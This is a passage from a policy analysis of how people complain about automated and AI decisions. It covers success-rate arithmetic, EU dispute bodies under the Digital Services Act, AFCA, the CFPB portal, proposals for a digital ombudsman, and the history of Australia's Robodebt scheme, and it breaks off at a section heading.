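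An early Cornell University study found that the department had received no complaints, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The state comptroller's audit of the department's work up to June 2025 still found very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Some complaints probably got lost. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

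The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Since all 32 companies had published something, neither review could identify an employer that uses a tool and publishes nothing. Rejected candidates would also have difficulty reporting such an employer, because they may not know that software ranked them.

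The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources meant it had to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Its argument about the lack of evidence is close to circular, because an agency that waits for complaints through a hotline that misdirects most of them will see little evidence of violations, however common they are.

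This may be changing. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making was one of its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

### What the success rate measures

Complaints often succeed, but their success rate does not measure how often the organisation gets things wrong. In the earlier example, 490 of the lender's 10,000 decisions that month were still wrong after officers had checked them, and 9,510 were right. Suppose that 10% of the wrongly treated applicants complain, that 0.5% of the rightly treated ones do, and that reviewers always reach the right answer. The lender then receives 49 justified complaints and about 48 unjustified ones, so about half of all complaints succeed, although only 4.9% of its decisions were wrong. The other 441 errors go unreported.

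Let *e* again be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly treated people who complain, and *b* the share of rightly treated people who complain. Then

success rate = (e × a) ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

The lender can count its complaints and see how many succeed, but it can't work out e from those figures without knowing a or b. The following invented cases, each with 10,000 decisions, show how much they matter:

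| Situation | Wrong decisions | Justified complaints | Unjustified complaints | Success rate | Errors nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender as above (a = 10%, b = 0.5%) | 490 | 49 | 48 | 51% | 441 |
| A more accurate model (a = 20%, b = 0.2%) | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 80 |
| Complaining is very easy (a = 30%, b = 3%) | 490 | 147 | 285 | 34% | 343 |
| Complaining is very hard (a = 2%, b = 0.03%) | 490 | 10 | 3 | 77% | 480 |

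The more accurate model makes about a fifth as many errors as the lender's, but complaints succeed at almost the same rate. When complaining becomes very easy, the success rate falls to 34%, although the lender corrects three times as many errors. When complaining is very hard, perhaps because the form is twelve pages long, only people who are sure of their case persist, and most of them succeed.

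Counting complaints can mislead in the same way. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets the government require organisations to report how many data protection complaints they receive. If the government published a ranking based on those counts, the lender with the twelve-page form would look best, with 13 complaints a month against 432 for the lender that made complaining easy.

Success rates also depend on the reviewers. An insurer that upholds 66% of its denials on appeal may have been right in most of those cases, or its staff may be reluctant to overrule their colleagues. A platform may restore a post it was right to remove because that takes less effort than defending the removal. Platforms reversed 30% of contested decisions and insurers about 34%, but we cannot infer from these similar rates that they make mistakes equally often.

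Reversals are still useful evidence. If the reviewers are right, the number of reversals is the minimum number of errors. The ICO's draft sensibly treats regular reversals as a possible sign of a fault in the system. But a low number of reversals does not show that the system works, and neither does a lack of complaints. ISO notes in its definition of customer satisfaction that customers who do not complain are not necessarily satisfied.

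The lender therefore has to audit decisions that nobody complained about. Reviewing complaints is a faster way to find individual errors. At an hour each, the 97 complaints reveal 49 errors, about five times as many per hour as reading a random sample of files. But the lender needs the random sample to estimate how many errors it made in all.

Complaints also give a distorted picture of who is affected. Suppose the 490 errors are split equally between native speakers and recent immigrants, and that 16% of the wrongly treated native speakers complain but only 4% of the immigrants do. The lender would receive 39 justified complaints from native speakers and 10 from immigrants, and might conclude that its model wrongly treated native speakers far more often. Some errors, such as approving loans that the lender should have refused, produce no complaints.

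An organisation can check its complaint process by taking a random sample of refused applicants who did not complain and reviewing their cases as if they had. If reviewers would reverse many of those refusals, too few people are complaining.

### AI on both sides of a complaint

AI tools make it easier to write a complaint. The law firm CMS reports in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that schools, healthcare organisations and public bodies are receiving many more complaints drafted with AI. These complaints tend to be long, and some cite laws or cases that don't exist. They may also open with legal threats, which makes an informal settlement harder. Staff still have to investigate them fairly, even though a complainant can generate another ten pages in a minute. CMS, which advises organisations on handling complaints, gives no counts, so the size of the problem is unclear.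 Baker McKenzie expects the number of AI-generated complaints to rise.

But the same tools may help someone who struggles with formal English to complain rather than give up. KFF mentions that AI could help patients appeal, which would matter where 99.7% of denials go unchallenged. If AI tools made complaining so easy that the lender received 432 complaints a month instead of 97, it would need three full-time reviewers instead of one, at an hour per complaint. They would correct 98 more errors a month and still find errors more than three times as fast as colleagues reading random files.

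CMS suggests that organisations consider word limits and structured formats. Word limits may hurt people with complicated cases, so a good form seems more promising. It could list the figures on the applicant's file, with space for her to mark which are wrong and give her evidence. A reviewer who needs only her payslip to check a figure would then spend little time on ten pages of invented case law. Staff should not discount a complaint because it looks AI-written, since its style has no bearing on facts such as how long the applicant has been in her job.

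Organisations that receive complaints can also use AI to process them. The Office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australian government agencies, uses it to summarise complaints so that staff can pass them to the right team and start with the most urgent. AI also fills in complaint forms from letters and emails, and an officer must confirm the entries. The office does not let AI decide what to do about a complaint or generate text for complainants.

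Using AI to sort complaints can do harm even if it doesn't decide them. If an AI summary leaves out a home buyer's Friday deadline, her lender may not deal with the complaint until Monday, and she would lose the house although nobody had decided against her. The lender could reduce this risk by asking for deadlines in a separate box on the complaint form and by having staff read the full text of a sample of complaints that the software ranked as less urgent.

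Answering complaints with AI is riskier. CMS warns of breaches of confidentiality, false statements and an impersonal tone that can make a conflict worse. If AI also decided the outcome, an applicant who had asked for a person because software misread her file would have her complaint decided by software, possibly with the same fault. That would not count as human intervention under the UK safeguards. AI is better suited to finding similar cases. Once a reviewer finds that the model misreads parental leave, software can search thousands of old files for the same pattern, and a person can then decide each case it finds.

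## Complaint handling provided by an outside body

An organisation that reviews its own decisions needs a reviewer who took no part in them, and a small organisation may have nobody suitable. Suppose a credit union with two loan officers buys the lender's software and handles 200 applications a month. If its applicants complain as often as the lender's, it will receive about two complaints a month, and the only person who can check one officer's refusal is the other officer, a close colleague. Fifty such credit unions would together receive about 97 complaints a month, enough work to justify employing a trained reviewer.

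Complaint handling as a service means that an organisation other than the deployer does some or all of this work. It might only collect complaints and pass them on, or it might investigate them and order the deployer to change its decision.

### Five forms of the service

A contractor can handle complaints in the deployer's name. The consulting firm KPMG sells this service to British financial companies. It supplied one bank with about 37 full-time staff, who cleared about 3,000 overdue complaints in six months, and the share of complaints closed within five days rose from 30.6% to 77.4%. KPMG also provides AI agents that summarise complaints and draft replies, which it says saved a building society 23.6 minutes per letter. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure speed, not whether complaints were decided correctly.

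A developer can run a complaint channel for the deployers that use its product. Australia's voluntary standard advises deployers to arrange this with their suppliers. If the credit union suspects that the model misreads parental leave, it sends the case to the software company, which can inspect the model and warn its other customers. The company knows the model best, but it has a commercial reason to blame the credit union's data. It also can't grant the loan, so the credit union still has to reconsider the application.

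An industry ombudsman decides complaints against all the firms in a sector. Australia's scheme for banks, insurers and other financial firms is the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). The firms must belong to it and fund it, and consumers can complain for free. AFCA can require documents from a firm, and its decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it.

A certified dispute body is a private organisation that a regulator has approved to settle a certain kind of dispute. The main examples handle disputes with social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Several of these bodies compete, and the complainant chooses between them.

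A public complaints portal passes complaints to companies and records the replies, but doesn't decide who is right. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has run one since 2011. Meyer (2025), who helped design the portal and strongly supports it, describes how it works in *Complaints.gov*. A consumer fills in a short form, and the system sends it to the company, which has about two weeks to investigate and report the outcome. The bureau then publishes the details, including the consumer's own account if she agrees. In 2024, the portal processed about 2.7 million complaints, and companies returned at least $93.5 million to complainants. That is only about $34 per complaint, but many people presumably wanted a corrected record or a straight answer rather than money.

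| Form | Who pays | Who decides | Does the result bind the deployer? | What evidence it can demand | What a small deployer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The deployer | The contractor's staff, within limits the deployer sets | Only as far as the contract provides | Whatever the contract allows | Trained staff without hiring them |
| Developer's channel | The developer, through the product's price | The developer on the fault, the deployer on the individual case | No | It holds the model, but needs the deployer's file | A technical diagnosis and warnings of faults found elsewhere |
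| Industry ombudsman (AFCA) | Member firms | The ombudsman | Yes, if the complainant accepts | Documents from member firms | An independent reviewer and a way to avoid court |
| Certified dispute body (EU platforms) | Mostly the platform | The body's reviewers | No | It can ask, but can't compel | An independent second opinion |
| Public portal (CFPB) | The public | The company | There is no ruling | The company's reply | A standard way to respond, and a view of competitors' complaints |

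An organisation can combine these forms. The credit union could use an ombudsman for independent decisions and the developer's channel to get the model repaired, since neither provides both.

### Why the deployer stays responsible

A lender that hires a contractor to handle complaints still owes the applicant a proper answer. The two companies can agree on which of them bears the cost of a mistake, but the applicant is not a party to that agreement. She didn't choose the contractor and can't take her business elsewhere if it is careless. If the duty passed to the contractor, a lender could escape it by hiring a cheap company with no money to compensate anyone.

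Some remedies are also available only from the lender, such as granting the loan, changing its pass mark or ending its use of the model. If the contractor confirms the figure of 4 months in the applicant's job without opening the payslip she sent, the lender has to put this right and may then recover its costs from the contractor.

The contract should therefore give the contractor the full file and either the power to reverse a refusal or a named officer at the lender who must act within days. It shouldn't pay the contractor per closed file, because that gives the contractor no reason to take the time to check whether other applicants have the same problem. The lender's own staff should also recheck a sample of rejected complaints, as they would for undisputed decisions.

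Even if an ombudsman such as AFCA ordered the lender to reconsider one refusal, the lender would still have to find the other applicants whose parental leave the model misread.

### Europe's dispute bodies for platform decisions

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act provides the fullest test of outside complaint handling for partly automated decisions. It lets people in the EU take a platform's moderation decision to an outside body, including a decision to leave up something they reported. Much of this moderation is automated, but the bodies examine whether the decision was right, not how the software reached it. National regulators certify the bodies, which cannot impose a binding settlement, according to the European Commission. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, counted eleven of them in September 2026.

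One of the largest outside bodies handling complaints is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. When a user submits a dispute, the Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the content. Its reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without seeing the content.

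Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the results for a year in which it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and by the end of March it had made some 10,200 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and reversed the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
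| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre reversed the platform's decision in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Including default decisions, users won 88% of the time, but that figure is a poor measure of the platforms' judgement because nobody independent had examined it in most of those cases. Like any success rate for complaints, the 59% doesn't measure how often moderation decisions are wrong overall.

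How often the Centre could review a case depended heavily on who held the evidence. When a user complained that a platform had left up a harmful post, the reviewers could open the link themselves, and they examined the content in about two thirds of 3,200 decisions. When the platform had removed the post, they saw it in only about a third of nearly 1,800 decisions. For suspended accounts, they received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspensions. Some platforms told the Centre that they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile.

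An applicant refused a loan, like a user whose account is suspended, lacks much of the evidence about the decision. She has her payslips, but the lender and the software company hold the recorded data, the score and the version of the model. An outside body that could request these records but not demand them might end up deciding most cases by default.

The platforms also gain little from cooperating. A platform that sends the content has to pay someone to find it, and then loses more often than not. If it sends nothing, it receives a decision it can ignore, although it risks attention from regulators because the Act requires it to engage with the dispute body in good faith.

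The average case took 65 days, and some took three months. A Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026. Such a wait may be acceptable for a photograph, but it is far too long for a driver who can't earn while suspended or a home buyer whose deadline is days away.

Demand has since grown. The Centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and more than doubled its review team in recent months, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Half of that year overlaps with the period above. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions and overruled the platform in 74% of them. Reported scams, where the rate was 86%, account for part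 of the rise from 59%. Without them the rate would still be roughly 71%, so reviewers must also have overruled platforms in a larger share of other cases.

### What happens after the decision

Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't know whether a platform has followed its decision. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

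User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms about this systematically. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report its results for 2025. The analysis comes from staff of User Rights itself and of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so both employers benefit if platforms take the system seriously. They use two measures:

| Measure | All platforms | TikTok | LinkedIn | Meta's platforms |
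|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended | 64.9% | Nearly 90% | Not given | About 13% |
| The complainant got what they asked for | Not given | 69% | 53% | Below 7% |

The percentages in the upper row include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. The lower row is closer to what complainants care about. Complainants against TikTok were about ten times as likely to get the result they wanted as those against Meta. The two groups may have had different kinds of dispute, but a gap this wide suggests that success depends more on the platform's willingness to change its decision than on the strength of the case.

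User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. That figure also includes decisions made without the evidence. In the cases that received a substantive legal review, the rate was 72.1%.

Before any ruling, User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation and invites the platform to reconsider. Platforms conceded at this stage in 35.8% of its completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. This step would suit AI complaints well, because many of them result from a simple factual error. An outside body could forward the car-loan applicant's payslip on the day it arrived and give the lender a week to correct her file, which might end the dispute without a reviewer having to study the model.

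### Are non-binding decisions worth having?

Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that outside dispute decisions can help address systemic problems as well as individual complaints. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about patterns is reasonable. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and the Act lists carrying out dispute decisions as one way to reduce them. In disputes brought by three civil society organisations, the Centre reversed the platforms' decisions 68% of the time. Those disputes gave regulators evidence that moderation was repeatedly missing hate speech against particular groups, which one person's complaint could not have shown.

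Eder and colleagues add that a well-reasoned decision helps someone judge whether to go to court. Few people sue over a car loan, but if the car-loan applicant did, an independent finding that the lender had misread her employment record would be useful evidence.

Neither benefit replaces a remedy. Hughes himself says that the content remains online in the vast majority of the hate-speech cases. A regulator may eventually make the platform improve its moderation, but that will come too late for the people the posts attacked.

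EU lawmakers left the decisions non-binding because, according to Sullivan and colleagues, experts and policymakers feared that binding decisions would in effect privatise the courts. That fear makes most sense where a private body would decide what people may say in public, and is much less persuasive where the question is whether someone has held her job for 4 months or 36. AFCA's decisions bind financial firms but not consumers who reject them, and a scheme for AI decisions could do the same. To protect deployers from bad rulings, the law could give them a few weeks to appeal to a court, and require them to comply if they don't appeal.

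### Who pays and who chooses

Europe's dispute bodies raise the worry that they will favour users, whereas the usual objection to an industry-funded complaints body is that it will come to favour industry. Platforms mostly pay the fees whatever the outcome, as the technology industry association CCIA Europe notes in *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024). But the user chooses the body, so a body that wants more cases has to attract users.

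An outside complaint body's risk of capture depends on who pays it and who can take their business elsewhere. A contractor that reverses too many of a lender's refusals may lose its contract. A dispute body that often agrees with platforms may lose users to a competitor that rules for users more often. Members of the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) pay for it, but neither they nor the people who complain about them can switch to a more favourable scheme.

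There is little sign so far that Appeals Centre Europe automatically sides with users. When it reviewed the content, it agreed with about two thirds of account suspensions and with 69% of decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation. But its reversal rates can't rule out a milder bias toward users, because nobody knows what the right rate would be. A regulator could test for this bias by giving the same 200 closed cases to several dispute bodies and comparing their decisions.

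The way a body charges can bias its decisions. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new body for complaints about illegal content, announced at its launch in September that platforms "will pay the costs for decisions found against them". If a body earned money only when the user won, it would have a direct financial interest in finding for users. Charging the platform the same fee whoever wins removes that interest, though the body still earns more by attracting more cases.

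Sullivan and colleagues think the bigger problem is that users pay nothing. They write from an industry perspective, drawing on the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject. They cite a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, which influenced the EU's law. Participants played a game that recreated content moderation. Platforms made more accurate decisions when disputes could be taken to an outside body. But in that version of the game, the outside body's decision was binding, and complainants paid a fee that the platform refunded only if they won.

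The EU's final law has neither feature, since decisions aren't binding and the fee for users is optional and nominal. Competition then removed the fee altogether. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, an Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary abolished one of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards the number of disputes over their quality, and they call for research into the effects. Because the experiment tested a different system, its results don't show how well the present one works.

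Whether a fee makes sense depends on what is at stake. Let *F* be a fee that the complainant gets back if she wins, *V* the value to her of winning, and *p* her chance of winning. Complaining is worthwhile when

p × V > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + V)

If a €10 fee is refunded to people who win, someone who values a restored post at €10 should complain only if their chance of winning is above 50%. For a loan worth €2,000 to the applicant, the threshold is about 0.5%. If people weighed the fee this way, it would deter many weak disputes about posts but almost none about loans. In practice, it would probably deter loan applicants who are short of money or unsure of their rights, and few wrongly treated people complain even when it's free. The case for charging people to dispute high-stakes AI decisions is therefore poor.

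Charging deployers per case has a drawback too. A $200 fee is trivial for a large bank, but it could exceed the credit union's profit on a small loan. The credit union might then give in to weak complaints to avoid the fee. An annual levy based on the number of decisions would avoid this problem. The body could add a charge for deployers that ignore its requests, which would penalise them for failing to respond but not for defending a correct decision.

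Letting complainants choose a body encourages forum shopping, where they pick the one most likely to agree with them. Choice also has benefits, because bodies compete on speed and offer different languages and expertise. One remedy is to have a single scheme for each sector, as Australian finance does, but then nobody has an alternative if it becomes slow or careless. Another is to keep several bodies and assign each case at random among those qualified to hear it. The bodies could still specialise, but could not attract cases by being lenient.

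The European Commission is now reviewing these problems. Its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, commissioned from outside researchers and published in November 2026, found that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation from both sides. It examined five problem areas: which decisions are eligible, how platforms share information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions. On 4 December the Commission invited comments for an evaluation of the whole DSA that will include dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

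### What a body for AI decisions would need

Article 21 deals with content moderation, so it does not help someone refused a loan or a job by an AI system. It may not cover AI companies' own services either. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which placed it under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the Commission describes dispute settlement as a route for users of online platforms, and the designation does not by itself make a search engine an online platform. A body that handles complaints about AI decisions would need its own legal basis, and the European experience suggests what that law should contain.

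The outside body first needs access to records, because it can't review anything without them. In the car-loan applicant's case, it would need the same records the lender should save for its own reviewer. It should be able to demand these from the software company as well as the lender, because a small deployer may not hold them. It should also be able to have the model rerun with her correct employment record and debts. If the company claims a trade secret, the body could examine the material without showing it to the applicant, much as EU law lets a court or data protection authority do.

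Deadlines should again depend on urgency. The body could ask for the file within two working days when someone is about to lose a home or an income, and within two weeks otherwise. The law should also require the lender to preserve its records as soon as it learns of the dispute.

Default decisions need to leave a deployer worse off for ignoring a request than for answering it, but the same decision won't suit every case. If a ride-hailing company doesn't explain why it suspended a driver, the body could order it to restore the account until it does. The body would need to allow for danger to others, though, such as when the company credibly suspects violence. A lender's silence shouldn't automatically get an applicant a loan, because she may be unable to repay it. The body could instead accept her account of the facts and require an officer to decide the application again on that basis within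 a week.

Published outcomes would let outsiders see which deployers cooperate. The body should report reviewed cases separately from defaults and say how many of its decisions each deployer carried out. It should also report complaints relative to the number of decisions each company makes, because otherwise the biggest companies will always look worst. Meyer notes that no American complaint form asked about AI specifically, but anyone could search the CFPB's published accounts for the word "human" and find customers who had been unable to reach one, including one who had tried 19 times in two days. Accounts this detailed can identify people, so the body would have to remove personal information and ask permission before publishing them.

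The body should also tell developers what it learns from complaints. Suppose 20 credit unions use the same software and each receives two complaints a year about parental leave. Each credit union may treat its two as isolated mistakes, but a body that hears all 40 can see that the software is the common factor. It could then ask the developer to investigate by a fixed date and to warn every credit union that uses the product, including those that have had no complaints. A small deployer may benefit more from that investigation and warning than from the review of its own two cases.

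An outside body can't help people who don't know it exists, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms still don't tell their users clearly about dispute bodies. Nearly half of the 24,000 disputes that reached the Centre were ineligible. Of the 8,749 cases User Rights received, it rejected 4,281, about half of them for falling outside Article 21. A lender's refusal letter should name the outside body, state what it can decide and give the deadline for going to it.

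### The AI Office's complaint tools

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the AI Act, already accepts complaints, but for a different purpose. Under Article 85 of the Act, people and organisations can report suspected infringements. The Commission provides an online form for complaints about developers and deployers of AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. Complainants must give a name, contact details and the country, and describe what happened. They can write in any official EU language, and they receive a reference number.

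A loan applicant would usually need to complain to a national authority rather than the AI Office. If her complaint falls outside the office's remit, the office will tell her and may, with her consent, forward it to the right authority. An authority with the power to act would investigate whether the lender or the software company broke the AI Act. In its description of the tool, the Commission doesn't promise a ruling on the complainant's own case, so she can't rely on a complaint to get the loan.

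The European Commission's separate *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on somebody else's general-purpose model complain that the model's developer has broken its obligations, for example by withholding required technical information. The lender's software company could use this channel if it had built its system on such a model, but the lender could use the channel only if it had itself become the provider of a system built on the model.

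A complaint to the Commission is the nearest official counterpart to a developer's channel for its customers. The developer's channel can lead to a repair within days if the developer is willing, and a complaint to the Commission can lead to enforcement if it isn't. However, the company complaining to the Commission has to make a reasoned case that a legal duty has been breached, and a model can give poor answers about parental leave, for example, without any such breach.

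### A digital ombudsman

People harmed by AI often can't tell which authority to approach. A tenant rejected by screening software may have a privacy, discrimination or consumer complaint, depending on the reason for the rejection, which she doesn't know. Meyer counted at least 176 federal and state agencies in the United States that take consumer complaints, each with its own form.

The Australian consumer organisation CHOICE proposed a digital ombudsman in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), its response to the government's guardrails. The ombudsman would take complaints about digital services, including AI, and refer them to another body where appropriate. Complainants would not have to work out which law applied. CHOICE wants a separate AI commissioner to enforce the guardrails, so the body settling individual disputes would not also punish companies.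 In CHOICE's survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 80% agreed that businesses should let customers speak to a person if they are unhappy with an AI decision. This shows support for human review, but not necessarily for a new ombudsman.

The proposal is short and doesn't specify who would fund the ombudsman, whether its decisions would bind companies or what records it could demand. Europe's experience suggests that these matter more than having one recognisable name. The proposal also doesn't specify which complaints the ombudsman would decide itself. AFCA already hears disputes about finance, and a second body with power over the same loan dispute would let applicants try both and let companies argue about which had authority.

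Meyer's plan for a national American portal, Complaints.gov, avoids this by leaving the existing agencies in place. It would start as a website that directs people to the right agency. Later the agencies could connect their own systems to it, so that a complaint would reach the right agency wherever it was first submitted. This would be cheaper and quicker to build than a new tribunal, and small agencies that still keep complaints in spreadsheets would get better tools. But a portal depends on the agencies behind it. The Federal Trade Commission collects millions of reports and doesn't respond to them, so sending it more wouldn't help the people who file them. The CFPB's system was still running when Meyer wrote in December 2025, although the acting director had vowed to close the bureau.

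A digital ombudsman could combine the two approaches by forwarding complaints to other bodies that can handle them and deciding the rest itself. It would send the car-loan applicant to AFCA but keep the tenant's case, because there is no obvious equivalent for tenant screening. It should remain responsible for a forwarded complaint until the other body accepts it. Otherwise, the privacy and consumer regulators might each refer the tenant to the other, and the tenant could lose the flat during the delay.

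## What went wrong in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded that people repay welfare benefits, though many had been entitled to them. In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. The harm went on for years in both countries, even though each had an ombudsman, independent judges or tribunals, and a formal right to object.

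Robodebt was a simple automated calculation and involved no machine learning. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), described it as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. The three duties are still relevant, because a person who receives a false debt notice needs an explanation and a way to contest it, whatever software produced it. Robodebt should also have been an easy case, because anyone who knew the method could check the sums by hand, which nobody can do with a complex model.

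### A false debt from a correct total

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights. She claims benefits only for those months and truthfully reports no income. Her earnings for the tax year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300. (This benefit rule is invented to keep the sums simple.)

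| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$700 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$350 |
| False overpayment per fortnight | None | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$4,550. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add, she would owe A$5,005, although she had reported everything correctly.

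Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, but employers could report the whole financial year instead. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Austaxpolicy points out that students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

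### How the department removed the human check

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. It used to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) includes long extracts from the report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that describe what changed.

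Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data without confirming it with anyone. It planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken its officers more than 43 years at the old rate. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

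The letters told people that they "need to tell us" about their income, although the department had not used any legal power to require an answer. The department deliberately left out the phone number of the team responsible so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that most would have their income averaged by default.

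Answering could be just as risky. The woman in the example might log on and confirm the A$26,000 shown beside her employer's name, because it was her correct income for the year. Nobody would have warned her that the department would then average the figure. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector.

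Robodebt made recipients disprove debts that a creditor would normally have to prove, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some former employers had closed. Even recipients who did owe money could not find out how much or why.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who criticised averaging while the scheme was running, puts the eventual cost of refunds, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

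### Warnings, complaints and rulings

The government had legal warnings before the scheme started. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and stated no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the proposal was being prepared.

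These lawyers understood the problem but had no power to stop the scheme. Frontline staff had even less influence. Compliance officers struggled to use the online system themselves but had instructions to send callers back to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency genuinely consult frontline staff on new programmes and require managers to respond to their feedback.

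The public complained quickly. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, and the national council of welfare organisations had written to the responsible minister to explain the averaging error. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the government responded by attacking its critics in the media.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and asked whether it was legal. Social Services gave him new legal advice that supported averaging. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, the department gave him a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled him. He reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules matched the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. An outside body that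 depends on an agency's account of its own system can therefore make things worse by endorsing a faulty system.

Tribunal members found the error and set aside some debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services disagreed with these rulings but did not refer them for appeal. It recalculated the debts in those cases and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

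Carney calculates that only about one wrong decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which would be roughly 400 of the 794,000 debts. Recipients first had to go through an internal review. To argue their case, they also had to work out what the department had done, and its documents made that almost impossible.

In August 2018, outside solicitors sent Social Services a draft opinion that income averaging was unlawful. The department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The government conceded only after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, rejected averaging in September 2019. In a second case that November, the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

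### Which duty would have stopped Robodebt

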